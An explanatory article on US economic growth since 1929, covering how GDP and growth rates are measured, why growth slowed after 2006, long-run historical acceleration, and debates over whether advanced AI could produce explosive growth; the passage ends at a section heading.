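# US Economic Growth Since 1929 and How Fast It Could Become Under Advanced AI

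## What does a growth rate measure, and how long does it take an economy to grow by half?

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services a country produces. Economists state it as a percentage a year. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years, steadily enough that many forecasters simply assume the rate will continue.

Artificial intelligence has called that habit into question. Some economists expect AI to add about a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth. Other economists and some AI researchers think growth could reach 20 or 30 per cent a year once machines do both the production and the research. Much of the disagreement is over how much human work machines will take over, and whether the work left to people would limit growth in the rest of the economy. Both groups use the same few measures, some of which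 are easy to misread.

### Output, prices and people

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces in a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the US national accounts, defines it in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the value of what private industry and government produce, less the goods and services they use up in producing it. A bakery that buys $1 of flour and sells a loaf for $3 adds $2 to GDP, and the miller and the farmer add the other $1. GDP also equals the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Subtracting imports keeps foreign production out of the total. When an American firm buys $1 million of foreign-made servers, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change.

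Nominal GDP measures output at current prices, so it can rise with prices even if output doesn't. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Suppose an economy makes only bread. In the first year its bakers sell 100 loaves at $2, and nominal GDP is $200. In the second year they sell 103 loaves at $2.10, and nominal GDP is $216.30. Nominal GDP has grown by 8.15 per cent, which combines a 3 per cent rise in the amount of bread with a 5 per cent rise in its price (1.03 × 1.05 = 1.0815). An actual economy makes many products, so statisticians replace the price of a loaf with an index that averages many price changes.

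Nominal and real growth can move in opposite directions. In August 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that nominal GDP had grown at an annual rate of 8.0 per cent in the second quarter, and real GDP at 1.5 per cent. For the third quarter, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put nominal growth at 6.2 per cent and real growth at 4.3 per cent. Nominal growth alone would have suggested that the economy was slowing. "Growth" without a qualifier means real growth.

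Real GDP also rises when there are more people to produce things. GDP per person adjusts for this. Its growth rate is roughly GDP growth minus population growth, so if GDP grows by 2.5 per cent and the population by 0.5 per cent, GDP per person grows by about 2 per cent.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. GDP per person can also rise when people work longer hours, but only up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* describes productivity growth as usually the most important source of long-term growth in incomes. It accounted for nearly all the growth in US business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent, hours worked at 0.1 per cent and output per hour at 3.6 per cent, according to official figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

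### Why a quarter's headline rate can mislead

Those quarterly figures are annualised. An annualised rate, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis explains it, is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for four quarters. The formula compounds the quarterly change:

annualised rate = (GDP this quarter ÷ GDP last quarter)⁴ − 1

In the agency's example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, a ratio of 1.0099, or growth of 1.0 per cent in three months. Raising that ratio to the fourth power gives 1.040, an annual rate of 4.0 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the 4.3 per cent rate for the third quarter of 2026 means that the economy was about 1.1 per cent larger than three months earlier.

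Annualising a quarter's growth makes it comparable with a year's, but it also magnifies anything unusual about those three months. EconoFact's *Is there a single value of GDP growth* (2021) describes two alternatives: comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year before, or comparing the averages of two whole years. These methods can give quite different rates. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment-research site, put real GDP in the third quarter only 2.3 per cent above its level a year earlier. Productivity growth shows a similar gap. It was 3.6 per cent at an annualised rate, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts it at 2.1 per cent over the year.

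First estimates also change. The release history in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) shows estimated growth for the last quarter of 2025 falling from 1.4 per cent in February to 0.7 in March and 0.5 in April. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.5 per cent to 2.2, and the third-quarter estimate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 in a month. That last revision changes the level of GDP by only about 0.2 per cent. But it changes the headline growth rate by 0.9 points, nine times the tenth of a point that the most cautious projections attribute to AI, so a single quarter cannot settle an argument about effects of that size.

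### From a growth rate to a number of years

Annual growth rates are hard to picture, and the difference between 2% and 3% sounds trivial. The time an economy takes to grow by half is easier to grasp.

Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that already includes the earlier growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis accordingly uses a variant of the compound-interest formula to calculate average annual growth. If g is the yearly rate as a decimal (0.02 for 2 per cent), then after n years the economy is (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size. For growth by half, set this equal to 1.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

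(1 + g)ⁿ = 1.5, so n = ln(1.5) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Putting 2 in place of 1.5 gives the doubling time.

| Growth per year | Years to grow by half | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.7 | 69.7 |
| 2% | 20.5 | 35.0 |
| 3% | 13.7 | 23.4 |
| 4% | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.6 |

At ordinary growth rates, dividing 41 by the percentage rate gives roughly the number of years an economy takes to grow by half, and dividing 70 by the rate gives the years it takes to double. These estimates are noticeably off at 30 per cent. Growing by half takes nearly three-fifths of the doubling time because, if the economy starts at 100, the remaining growth from 150 to 200 is a rise of only a third.

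An extra percentage point of growth makes a much larger difference to this time when growth is slow. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year grows by half almost seven years sooner than one growing at 2 per cent, while going from 20 to 30 per cent shortens the time by about eight months. The result also depends on whether a quarterly or a yearly growth rate is used. At the annualised rate of 4.3 per cent from the third quarter of 2026, an economy would grow by half in under ten years. At the 2.3 per cent recorded over the whole year, it would take about eighteen.

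### Growth accounting

A growth rate carries no information about its own causes. Growth accounting is the standard method for dividing it up. It assigns part of the growth in output to additional capital (machines, buildings, software) and part to additional labour, and the remainder is total factor productivity, or TFP:

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth + TFP growth

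Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 per cent. Statisticians can't observe α directly, so they use capital's share of total costs, reasoning that firms pay for each input roughly in proportion to what it adds to output.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) does this calculation for private business outside farming. Its labour measure is hours worked, adjusted for the workforce's age, education and sex. The adjustment uses wages as weights, so a shift towards better-paid groups counts as more labour. In 2025 output grew by 2.6 per cent, capital by 2.7, labour by 1.1, and the two inputs combined by 1.7. These figures imply an α of about 0.38.

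| 2025 | Growth (%) | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Labour | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| TFP | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
| Output | 2.6 | – | 2.6 |

(The contributions add to 2.5 because of rounding.) The method also works for output per hour, or labour productivity, which rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 points, the changing composition of the workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8. (These add to 2.1 because of rounding.)

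TFP growth may be a fair measure of the pace of technology over decades, but not over a single year. It was 1.5 per cent in 2024, almost double the 2025 figure, and it is hard to believe that invention slowed by half in twelve months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that TFP also reflects efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses, among other things. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes errors in measuring output or inputs.

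AI can contribute to growth through more than one part of this split. Official statisticians count software and research as capital, and in 2024 this intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7 percent growth in business capital. When a company buys AI software, the purchase therefore counts first as added capital, and TFP includes only the output growth that the added inputs don't explain.

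A TFP forecast also needs adjusting before it can serve as a GDP forecast. The business sector excludes government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing, so an extra point of growth there raises GDP growth by less than a point if growth elsewhere is unchanged. Investment, however, adds to GDP growth, because higher TFP makes new machines more profitable and firms install more of them. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the formula above implies that output per unit of labour grows at a rate of TFP growth ÷ (1 − α). With α at 0.38, a lasting extra point of TFP growth adds about 1.6 points to that rate. Economists who agree on AI's effect on TFP can therefore publish different growth forecasts, depending on whether they include this investment response.

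### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a new technology eventually lets an economy produce 10 per cent more than it otherwise would, and firms take ten years to adopt it. If the economy was growing at 2 per cent a year, it grows at about 3 per cent during those ten years and then returns to 2 per cent. This is a level effect because it permanently raises the level of output but not its growth rate. A growth effect would be a permanent increase in the growth rate, such as from 2 per cent to 3 per cent.

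Suppose an economy with the level effect and one with the growth effect both start at 100. After ten years each stands at about 134, against 122 for an economy that never had the technology, and nobody could tell the two apart from their output figures. After fifty years the economy with the level effect has reached 296 and the one with the growth effect 438, against 269 without the technology. The level effect lets an economy reach each later level of output about five years sooner, and that lead does not grow. With the growth effect, the economy takes fourteen years instead of twenty each time it grows by half.

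A decade of faster growth could therefore come from a technology that improves production once or from one that keeps raising the rate at which further improvements arrive. To tell which it is in advance, we need to understand how the technology raises growth.

### Explosive growth, superexponential growth and singularities

The most ambitious projections for AI are of "explosive growth", which Tom Davidson defined in a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as growth of 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent world rate. An economy growing that fast doubles every two to three years. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

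Growth at any constant rate, whether 2 per cent or 30, is exponential. Growth is superexponential when the yearly rate keeps rising. Suppose an economy starts at 2 per cent and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Output first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25. The total time approaches 50 years but never exceeds it, however many doublings there are, so on paper output becomes infinite in year 50. Economists call such a date a singularity. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power ε greater than zero, the singularity comes 1 ÷ (ε × initial growth rate) years from the start. In the example ε is 1; if it were 0.5, the singularity would come in year 100. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must stop applying at some point before the singularity.

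Superexponential growth does not always lead to a singularity. If the growth rate began at 2 per cent and rose by 0.1 percentage points every year, growth would be superexponential from the start, but the rate would take 280 years to reach 30 per cent and there would never be a singularity. An economy growing at a steady 30 per cent is explosive in Davidson's sense but not superexponential.

Authors use "explosive growth" in two senses. Some mean growth above a threshold, usually 30 per cent a year. Others, mostly in theoretical papers, mean a growth rate that keeps rising, whatever its present level. A proof that a model is explosive in the second sense may not show whether growth would pass 30 per cent within a decade or only after several centuries.

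## How long has the US economy taken to grow by half, and why was it slow after 2006?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual record of real GDP begins in 1929. The table below uses that record as republished in *Real Gross Domestic Product* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' online database. For each of eight starting years, it shows the first full year in which output reached 1.5 times its level in the starting year.

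| Start | Output at start | Target (× 1.5) | First year at target | Years taken | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1,191 | 1,787 | 1942 | 13 | 4.1% |
| 1939 | 1,312 | 1,969 | 1942 | 3 | 15.0% |
| 1950 | 2,459 | 3,688 | 1962 | 12 | 3.7% |
| 1960 | 3,500 | 5,250 | 1969 | 9 | 4.7% |
| 1973 | 6,106 | 9,160 | 1988 | 15 | 3.0% |
| 1983 | 7,642 | 11,463 | 1996 | 13 | 3.4% |
| 1995 | 11,413 | 17,120 | 2012 | 17 | 2.5% |
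| 2006 | 16,433 | 24,650 | not by 2025 | about 20 | 2.0% |

Amounts are in billions of dollars at 2017 prices. Average growth covers the period from the starting year to the first year that reached the target, or to 2025 in the last row.

The table rounds each period up to a whole number of years. Output in 1987, 1995 and 2011 came within half a per cent of the targets for the periods starting in 1973, 1983 and 1995 respectively, so each of those periods was about a year shorter than the table suggests. The choice of starting year matters more than the rounding. In 1983 the economy was recovering from a recession and could bring idle workers and factories back into use, whereas 1929, 1973 and 2006 each came shortly before a slump.

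### Depression and war

Between 1929 and 1933 real GDP fell by 26 per cent. Nominal GDP fell further, by 45 per cent, because prices also fell. Output then grew by more than 9 per cent a year until 1937, but it did not regain its 1929 level until 1936. After a shorter slump in 1938, output in 1939 was only 10 per cent higher than in 1929.

Technology kept improving in the meantime. *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites work by the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright documenting rapid productivity growth in manufacturing, electricity and rail transport during the 1920s and 1930s. American firms could probably have produced far more than they were selling if they had received more orders, and the government placed those orders when it rearmed.

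Real GDP rose by 17.7 per cent in 1941, 18.9 per cent in 1942 and 17.0 per cent in 1943. At that pace, an economy grows by half in two and a half years. The fastest growth outside the war was 12.9 per cent, in 1936, and growth has not exceeded 8 per cent in any year since 1951.

Little of this growth reached households. The federal government controlled prices and wages, rationed goods and directed industry through the War Production Board. Factories stopped making cars for civilians, and production of household appliances and new homes fell steeply or stopped. GDP counts bombers as well as cars, so growth of 18 per cent is a poor guide to how living standards changed. The inflation-adjusted figures are also less reliable than usual, because officials set many of the prices that statisticians use to calculate them.

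Output fell by more than 13 per cent between 1944 and 1947 as the government stopped buying weapons. Growing by half took 18 years from 1944, compared with three years from 1939. The war shows that a large industrial economy can grow by 17 or 18 per cent a year for three years if it has idle capacity and a government willing to buy what it produces. It is much weaker evidence about an economy where most workers already have jobs at the start.

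### Post-war growth, the slowdown after 1973 and the revival of 1995

Real GDP grew by an average of 4.0 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. Firms adapted wartime technologies to civilian use, and the damaged economies of Europe and Japan needed American exports. Baily and colleagues also describe less dramatic changes, such as power plants and steel mills becoming more productive, supermarkets replacing small shops, and managers reorganising offices around mainframe computers that handled payroll.

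Their growth accounting for the business sector shows how productivity changed in the decades that followed.

| Average % a year | Output per hour | TFP | More capital per hour | Workforce composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.34 | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 1973–95 | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.79 | about 0.2 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.26 |

After 1973, growth in output per hour fell by more than half, and nearly all of the drop came from slower TFP growth. Economists have never agreed on the cause. Baily and colleagues list higher oil prices, new regulation, slower growth in research spending, labour disputes and the fading benefit of the interstate highways once the network was largely built.

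From 1973 to 1995, GDP growth held up better than productivity growth because the workforce was expanding. The baby-boom generation was reaching working age, and many more women were taking paid jobs. GDP grew by an average of 2.9 per cent a year, about a percentage point less than before. At that rate the economy could grow by half in 15 years despite mediocre productivity growth, but after 2006 it would not get the same help from a growing workforce.

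Productivity growth doubled in the mid-1990s, and economists mostly agree that the reason was faster improvement in information technology. Baily and colleagues trace that improvement partly to competition. The chipmaker AMD began selling processors comparable to Intel's, which pushed Intel to release faster chips sooner. As computers became better and cheaper, firms bought more of them, and this created a market for new software that made the machines more useful. TFP growth in computers and electronics reached 10.3 per cent a year in 1995–2004, up from 7.4 per cent in 1987–95. Retailers and wholesalers used the technology to reorganise their supply chains, and large chains expanded at the expense of less productive competitors.

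In 1987, eight years before this revival, the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Baily and colleagues, computers were then still a very small share of the country's capital, too small to have had much effect on total output.

The revival added about 1.7 percentage points to growth in output per hour and lasted nine years. By 2004 the economy was 35 per cent larger than in 1995, but because of the slowdown and the recession that followed, it took another eight years for the total increase to reach 50 per cent. This makes the revival's effect easy to miss in the table.

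### Thirteen years or twenty?

The claim that the economy grew by half in the 13 years after 2006 is true only of nominal GDP. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* gives $13,816 billion for 2006, so the target is:

13,816 × 1.5 = 20,723

Nominal GDP was $20,657 billion in 2018, just short of this, and $21,540 billion in 2019. That is indeed 13 years. Real GDP, however, had risen from 16,433 to 20,716 in the same period:

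20,716 ÷ 16,433 = 1.26

The US produced 26 per cent more in 2019 than in 2006. Prices rose by about 24 per cent over the same period, and the two increases together account for the 56 per cent rise in nominal GDP (1.26 × 1.24 = 1.56).

Such a gap between nominal and real growth is normal. During the inflation of the 1970s, nominal GDP grew by half in only five years from 1973, while real GDP rose by 15 per cent.

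We need quarterly data to see when real GDP reached its own target of 24,650. The quarterly version of FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* is neither annualised nor seasonally adjusted, so four quarters add up to a year. The quarters of 2025 sum to 23,943, which is 45.7 per cent above 2006. An earlier estimate, from April 2026 in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, put the rise at 45.1 per cent, so revisions have barely changed the figure. The four quarters to September 2026 sum to 24,383, or 48.4 per cent above 2006.

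Output in the third quarter of 2026 was 50.8 per cent above its level in the third quarter of 2006, the first time this comparison had shown growth of more than half. Output for the whole of 2026 will probably still be just under 50 per cent above that of 2006, because reaching 50 per cent would require fourth-quarter output to be 4.3 per cent higher than a year before, and third-quarter output was 2.5 per cent higher. Growth by half after 2006 therefore took 20 years on the quarterly comparison and will probably have taken 21 on the table's method.

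The economy also took 20 or 21 years to grow by half when measured from any year between 1999 and 2005, so the slow growth isn't just a result of starting in 2006. However, all of these periods include the same recession.

### A deep recession and a slower trend

The recession of 2007 to 2009 was severe. Output fell by 3.9 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2009, and unemployment later peaked at 10 per cent. Real GDP for 2009 as a whole was slightly below its 2006 level, so after three years the economy was no closer to growing by half.

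A recession can delay growth without permanently reducing it, because output usually grows faster than normal while firms rehire people and restart idle equipment. Real GDP rose by 42 per cent in the ten years after the low point of 1982, and by the same percentage in the ten years after the low point of 1991. In the ten years after the low point of 2009, it rose by only 27 per cent, even though the economy had more lost output to recover.

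A rough calculation shows how much each problem contributed. Real GDP grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2006, a rate at which it grows by half in 12 years. Had growth returned to that rate in 2009, the economy would have passed the target in about 2021, or three years late. In fact it grew by about 2.4 per cent a year after 2009, which cost roughly another five years. (The pandemic made little difference to the average. Output fell by 2.2 per cent in 2020 and rose by 6.1 per cent in 2021, and growth from 2019 to 2025 still averaged about 2.4 per cent a year.)

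In *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017) set out to explain the slow growth after 2009. They compared the seven years from mid-2009 to mid-2016 with the recoveries from the recessions of the early 1980s, the early 1990s and 2001. Because the recession that ended in 2009 was much deeper, they first had to remove the growth that comes from putting unemployed people back to work.

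Fernald and colleagues did this with Okun's law, a statistical relationship the economist Arthur Okun described in 1962. When unemployment falls, output tends to grow faster than its trend. They estimated that when unemployment falls by one percentage point, business output per person aged 16 or over rises by about 2 per cent. They subtracted this effect from growth in each recovery and compared the remaining growth.

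Business output per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 2009 to 2016. Falling unemployment accounted for about 1.5 points of this, leaving underlying growth of less than 0.3 per cent. Underlying growth in the three earlier recoveries was 2.1 per cent a year. The shortfall of 1.8 points a year added up to 13.5 per cent of output by 2016.

| Underlying growth, percentage points a year | Earlier recoveries | 2009–16 | Shortfall |
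|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, including the investment it brings | 1.48 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Labour force participation | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.85 |
| Capital relative to output | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Workforce skills and experience | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Other changes in hours worked | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Business output per person | 2.07 | 0.26 | 1.81 |

The shortfalls do not add up exactly because of rounding. The TFP row divides TFP growth by 1 − α to include the investment response. Without this adjustment, TFP growth fell from 1.0 to 0.3 per cent a year.

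Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.7 per cent in 2016, 3 points lower than at the bottom of the recession. Much of the decline came from ageing, since the oldest baby boomers turned 65 in 2011. Fernald and colleagues calculated that changes in the population's age, education, sex and marital status explained 1.2 points of a 1.8-point fall between 2010 and 2016. The other 0.6 points came from lower participation within these groups, for which there is no agreed explanation.

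Both problems began before the crash. Statistical tests for a sudden change in TFP growth date it to early 2006, nearly two years before the recession started. Methods that allow for a gradual change put the slowdown earlier, and Baily and colleagues place the end of the productivity revival in 2004. *The Disappointing Recovery in U.S. Output after 2009* (Hall, Stock and Watson, 2018) cites a 2007 study that already discussed a productivity slowdown after 2004. The Congressional Budget Office had also forecast in 2006 that participation would fall as the baby boomers retired.

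The comparison depends on its baseline. The earlier recoveries include the computer boom of the late 1990s, so part of the apparent shortfall is the end of an exceptional period. Productivity growth after 2004 looks fairly ordinary compared with 1973–95. The labour supply had changed, however, because the workforce was expanding during the earlier slowdown, while the baby boomers were starting to retire during the later one.

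### Was weak demand, low investment or poor measurement to blame?

Growth accounting shows where the shortfall was, but TFP is calculated as a remainder, so a fall in it could have many causes. The recession itself is an obvious possible cause, because firms and governments may have spent too little for too long.

Fernald and colleagues tested this with a second method. Starting from conditions in 2009, they used 123 economic series to forecast how a normal recovery would proceed. Actual GDP growth fell short of the forecast by 0.57 percentage points a year. Government purchases accounted for 0.31 points of that, partly because of federal budget cuts in 2013 and a slow recovery in state and local spending. Household consumption accounted for 0.26 points, about half of it in housing and financial services.

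Weak demand therefore slowed the recovery. It is a less convincing explanation for why output was still 13 per cent below its earlier path in 2016, because unemployment was back to normal by then. If a lack of customers had still been holding output down that much, many more people should have been out of work.

However, a recession can do permanent damage, which economists call hysteresis. People who lose their jobs may stop looking for new ones, and firms may abandon research or investment. Fernald and colleagues looked for such effects in productivity, labor force participation and the capital stock, and concluded that they were small. The timing of the TFP slowdown is evidence that the recession did not cause it. They also note that participation did not fall comparably after the two recessions of the early 1980s.

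The evidence on participation leaves more room for doubt, because the fall within groups is unexplained. But that fall was only about a third of the total decline, so even if the recession caused all of it, it would explain roughly 0.3 points of the 1.8-point shortfall. Slower productivity growth may also have deepened the recession. Fernald and colleagues cite research suggesting that this could have happened because people who expect slower productivity growth cut back their spending and investment plans.

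Investment was lower than in previous recoveries. The usual view is that slow growth caused this, since a firm that expects fewer workers and customers needs fewer machines. By 2016 the ratio of capital to output was back on its earlier trend, and it accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the annual shortfall in growth.

Standard theory predicts that the ratio of capital to output will rise above its trend when TFP and the labour force grow more slowly, but by 2016 it had not. More investment may have been on its way, or something may have been holding it back. Fernald and colleagues mention two possibilities from other research: dominant firms that profit from limiting their output, and the move of factories abroad. Low investment may therefore have been a separate problem, but probably a secondary one.

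Measurement error is harder to rule out, because many benefits of information technology have no market price. But it could explain the slowdown only if it had grown. If the statistics understated growth by half a percentage point both before and after 2004, correcting them would raise both rates without changing the slowdown. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that such errors have long existed, with no sign that they have worsened. They also found no statistical link between an industry's productivity growth and changes in the federal regulations that apply to it.

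### Are the great inventions behind us?

The economist Robert Gordon offers a less hopeful explanation. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he argues, as Baily and colleagues summarise him, that many innovations introduced between 1870 and 1970 were improvements that a country can make only once. Building sewers makes a city far healthier, but the gain can't be repeated once every house is connected. These inventions had level effects, and productivity growth slowed once the country had finished adopting them.

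The record since 1973 fits this quite well. TFP grew slowly for two decades, quickly for nine years and then slowly again. In private business outside farming, it rose by 1.5 per cent a year in 1995–2004 and 0.6 per cent a year in 2004–2023. The computer revival resembles one of Gordon's one-time gains, and Hall and colleagues prefer this explanation for the post-2004 slowdown. Retailers, for example, could reorganise around computers only once, and the easiest improvements came first.

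A second cause appears in the industry figures. TFP growth in computers and electronics fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per cent a year after 2004, and in manufacturing as a whole it fell from 2.1 per cent to about zero. Baily and colleagues attribute much of this to companies moving high-volume electronics production overseas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American companies kept much of the design work, but official statistics record it outside manufacturing and do not fully capture it. Some of the apparent technological slowdown may therefore be due to production moving overseas.

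The economic historian Joel Mokyr disagrees with Gordon about the future. He thinks many of the advances since 1870 came from better scientific methods and instruments, which will keep producing new inventions. There is some evidence on each side. Several studies find that the research behind each advance has become more expensive, while Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that finds no long-term decline in high-quality patents.

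Inventions may also be slow to spread. Research that Baily and colleagues cite finds that leading firms have kept improving while the rest have fallen further behind. If so, productivity could be growing slowly even though invention continues at its old pace, and the remedy would be faster adoption of existing technologies.

Gordon's account of why growth slowed is persuasive, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Someone in 1990 could have used the same reasoning to rule out the revival that began in 1995, and nothing in the record shows that another invention as useful as electricity is impossible.

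### Two per cent a year since 1870

All these changes look small over a longer period. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes US growth as stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Output per person has stayed near that trend through the spread of electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Analysts at the asset manager BlackRock found the same trend, according to a Reuters column carried by Zawya. They identified two notable periods of faster growth, in the late nineteenth century and the 1990s, apart from the swings around the Second World War.

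Computing is the most striking case. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Someone who knew in 1970 how fast computers would improve could easily have predicted a large acceleration in growth, but no such acceleration has lasted more than a decade.

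One reading of this record is that no single technology changes the long-run growth rate. Each invention affects only some of the work of producing things, and the rest of the economy limits how much it can add to output. Several of the inventions also improved research by giving scientists better instruments, but Jones notes that even these seem to have left the long-run rate unchanged. On this reading, AI would have to differ from electricity and computers in some important way to raise growth permanently.

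The other reading starts from the fact that old technologies stop adding to growth. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. Growth would then have slowed without electricity, and slowed again without computers. If AI is the next in the series, it might not speed up growth at all and still be very valuable, because growth would otherwise be 1 per cent or less.

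A chart of GDP per person cannot show which reading is right, because nobody can observe the same century without electricity. But the productivity figures support the second reading. Growth rose when computers were improving fastest and firms were reorganising around them, and it fell when that period ended. A single technology can evidently change the growth rate for a decade, and a succession of them has kept the long-run average near 2 per cent.

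That average also obscures slow periods. Output per person growing at 2 per cent a year increases almost twentyfold over 150 years, so a slow decade or two is barely visible on a chart of the whole period. Yet twenty years of growth at 1 per cent instead of 2 leaves output per person 18 per cent lower than it would have been. Growth has been slow in the recent past too. Total GDP has grown by 2.0 per cent a year since 2006 while the population has also been rising, so output per person must have grown more slowly than its trend. From 2009 to 2016, GDP per person aged 16 or over grew by only 1.0 per cent a year, even though unemployment was falling.

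The 2 per cent rate does not hold before 1870 either. Estimates quoted by Baily and colleagues put growth in output per person at 0.7 per cent a year from 1700 to 1820, 1.3 per cent from 1820 to 1870 and 2.0 per cent over the following century. At those rates, output per person would take 58, 31 and about 20 years respectively to grow by half.

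## Has growth ever sped up tenfold before?

World growth has sped up tenfold before, but over centuries or longer. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy puts growth in world output at about 0.3 per cent a year in 1400 and 3 per cent in 1900. The previous tenfold rise, from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, took thousands of years. Simply extending that pattern would give another tenfold rise, to 30 per cent, within decades.

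Most of the early evidence concerns population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew roughly as fast as the number of people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled population estimates reaching back a million years. They imply these average growth rates:

| Period | World population growth per year | Years to grow by half |
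|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,100 |
| AD 1–1700 | 0.075% | about 540 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | 104 |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 69 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.88% | 46 |
| 1950–1990 | 1.9% | 22 |

The early rows are very uncertain. Estimates for dates after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while estimates for earlier dates draw on archaeology. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies most of the figures, implied that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

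Long averages also hide slowdowns. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, then by less than 0.06 per cent a year from AD 1 to 800. Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1500. Modern growth is far faster than ancient growth, but the data cannot show whether the increase was gradual or sudden.

### More people, more ideas

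Kremer explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which families just replace themselves. The second is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a larger population produces more ideas. Ideas are also non-rival, meaning that any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once.

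Let A be the level of technology and p the population. The amount of land is fixed, so output is A × pᵝ, where β is below one because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then A ÷ p¹⁻ᵝ. When technology improves, population rises until income is back where it started, which requires

population growth = technology growth ÷ (1 − β)

Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − β is a third, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports at least 3 per cent more people. If each person adds to technology at a rate g, technology grows at g × p, and therefore

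population growth = g × p ÷ (1 − β)

The growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is faster than exponential and mathematically ends in a singularity, where population becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the pattern and predicted, presumably in jest, that this would happen to world population on Friday 13 November 2026.

The equation fits most of the record well. Kremer estimated that each extra billion people raised population growth by about 0.52 percentage points. That implies growth of 0.85 per cent in 1900, when the actual rate was 0.83. For 1980 it implies 2.3 per cent, well above the actual 1.8.

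Random errors in the ancient figures probably do not explain the fit. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth over the next period looks too high. Such errors therefore make small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what Kremer found. A bias across all the estimates would be more serious, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have expected a different pattern from Kremer's, in which population jumps after a major invention and then levels off.

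Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land should have advanced further, because they started with more people. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then by Australia's hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had neither the boomerang nor a way to make fire, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of five regions falling into that order at random is 1 in 120.

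The ranking is suggestive, but the model predicts the sizes poorly. To match the Old World's population in 1500, Kremer has to assume that population affects growth about six times as strongly as he estimated from the world data. Even then, the model predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36. Differences in land quality or in the dates of separation may explain part of the gap.

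The feedback stopped when extra output no longer led to extra people. As technology improved faster, population could not keep up, so incomes rose. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more income for the time they spent raising them. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in the richer countries. Since then, new ideas have made people richer without increasing the population, and growth in the leading economies soon stopped accelerating.

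Smaller families alone cannot explain why growth became steady, because world population still quadrupled between 1875 and 1990. In Kremer's simple model, that should have made technology improve four times as fast. Charles Jones had proposed in 1992 that each advance makes the next one harder to find. If so, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires their number to keep rising. Kremer showed that a model with this assumption can fit both the ancient acceleration and the steady modern rate.

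### Roodman's forecast of an explosion

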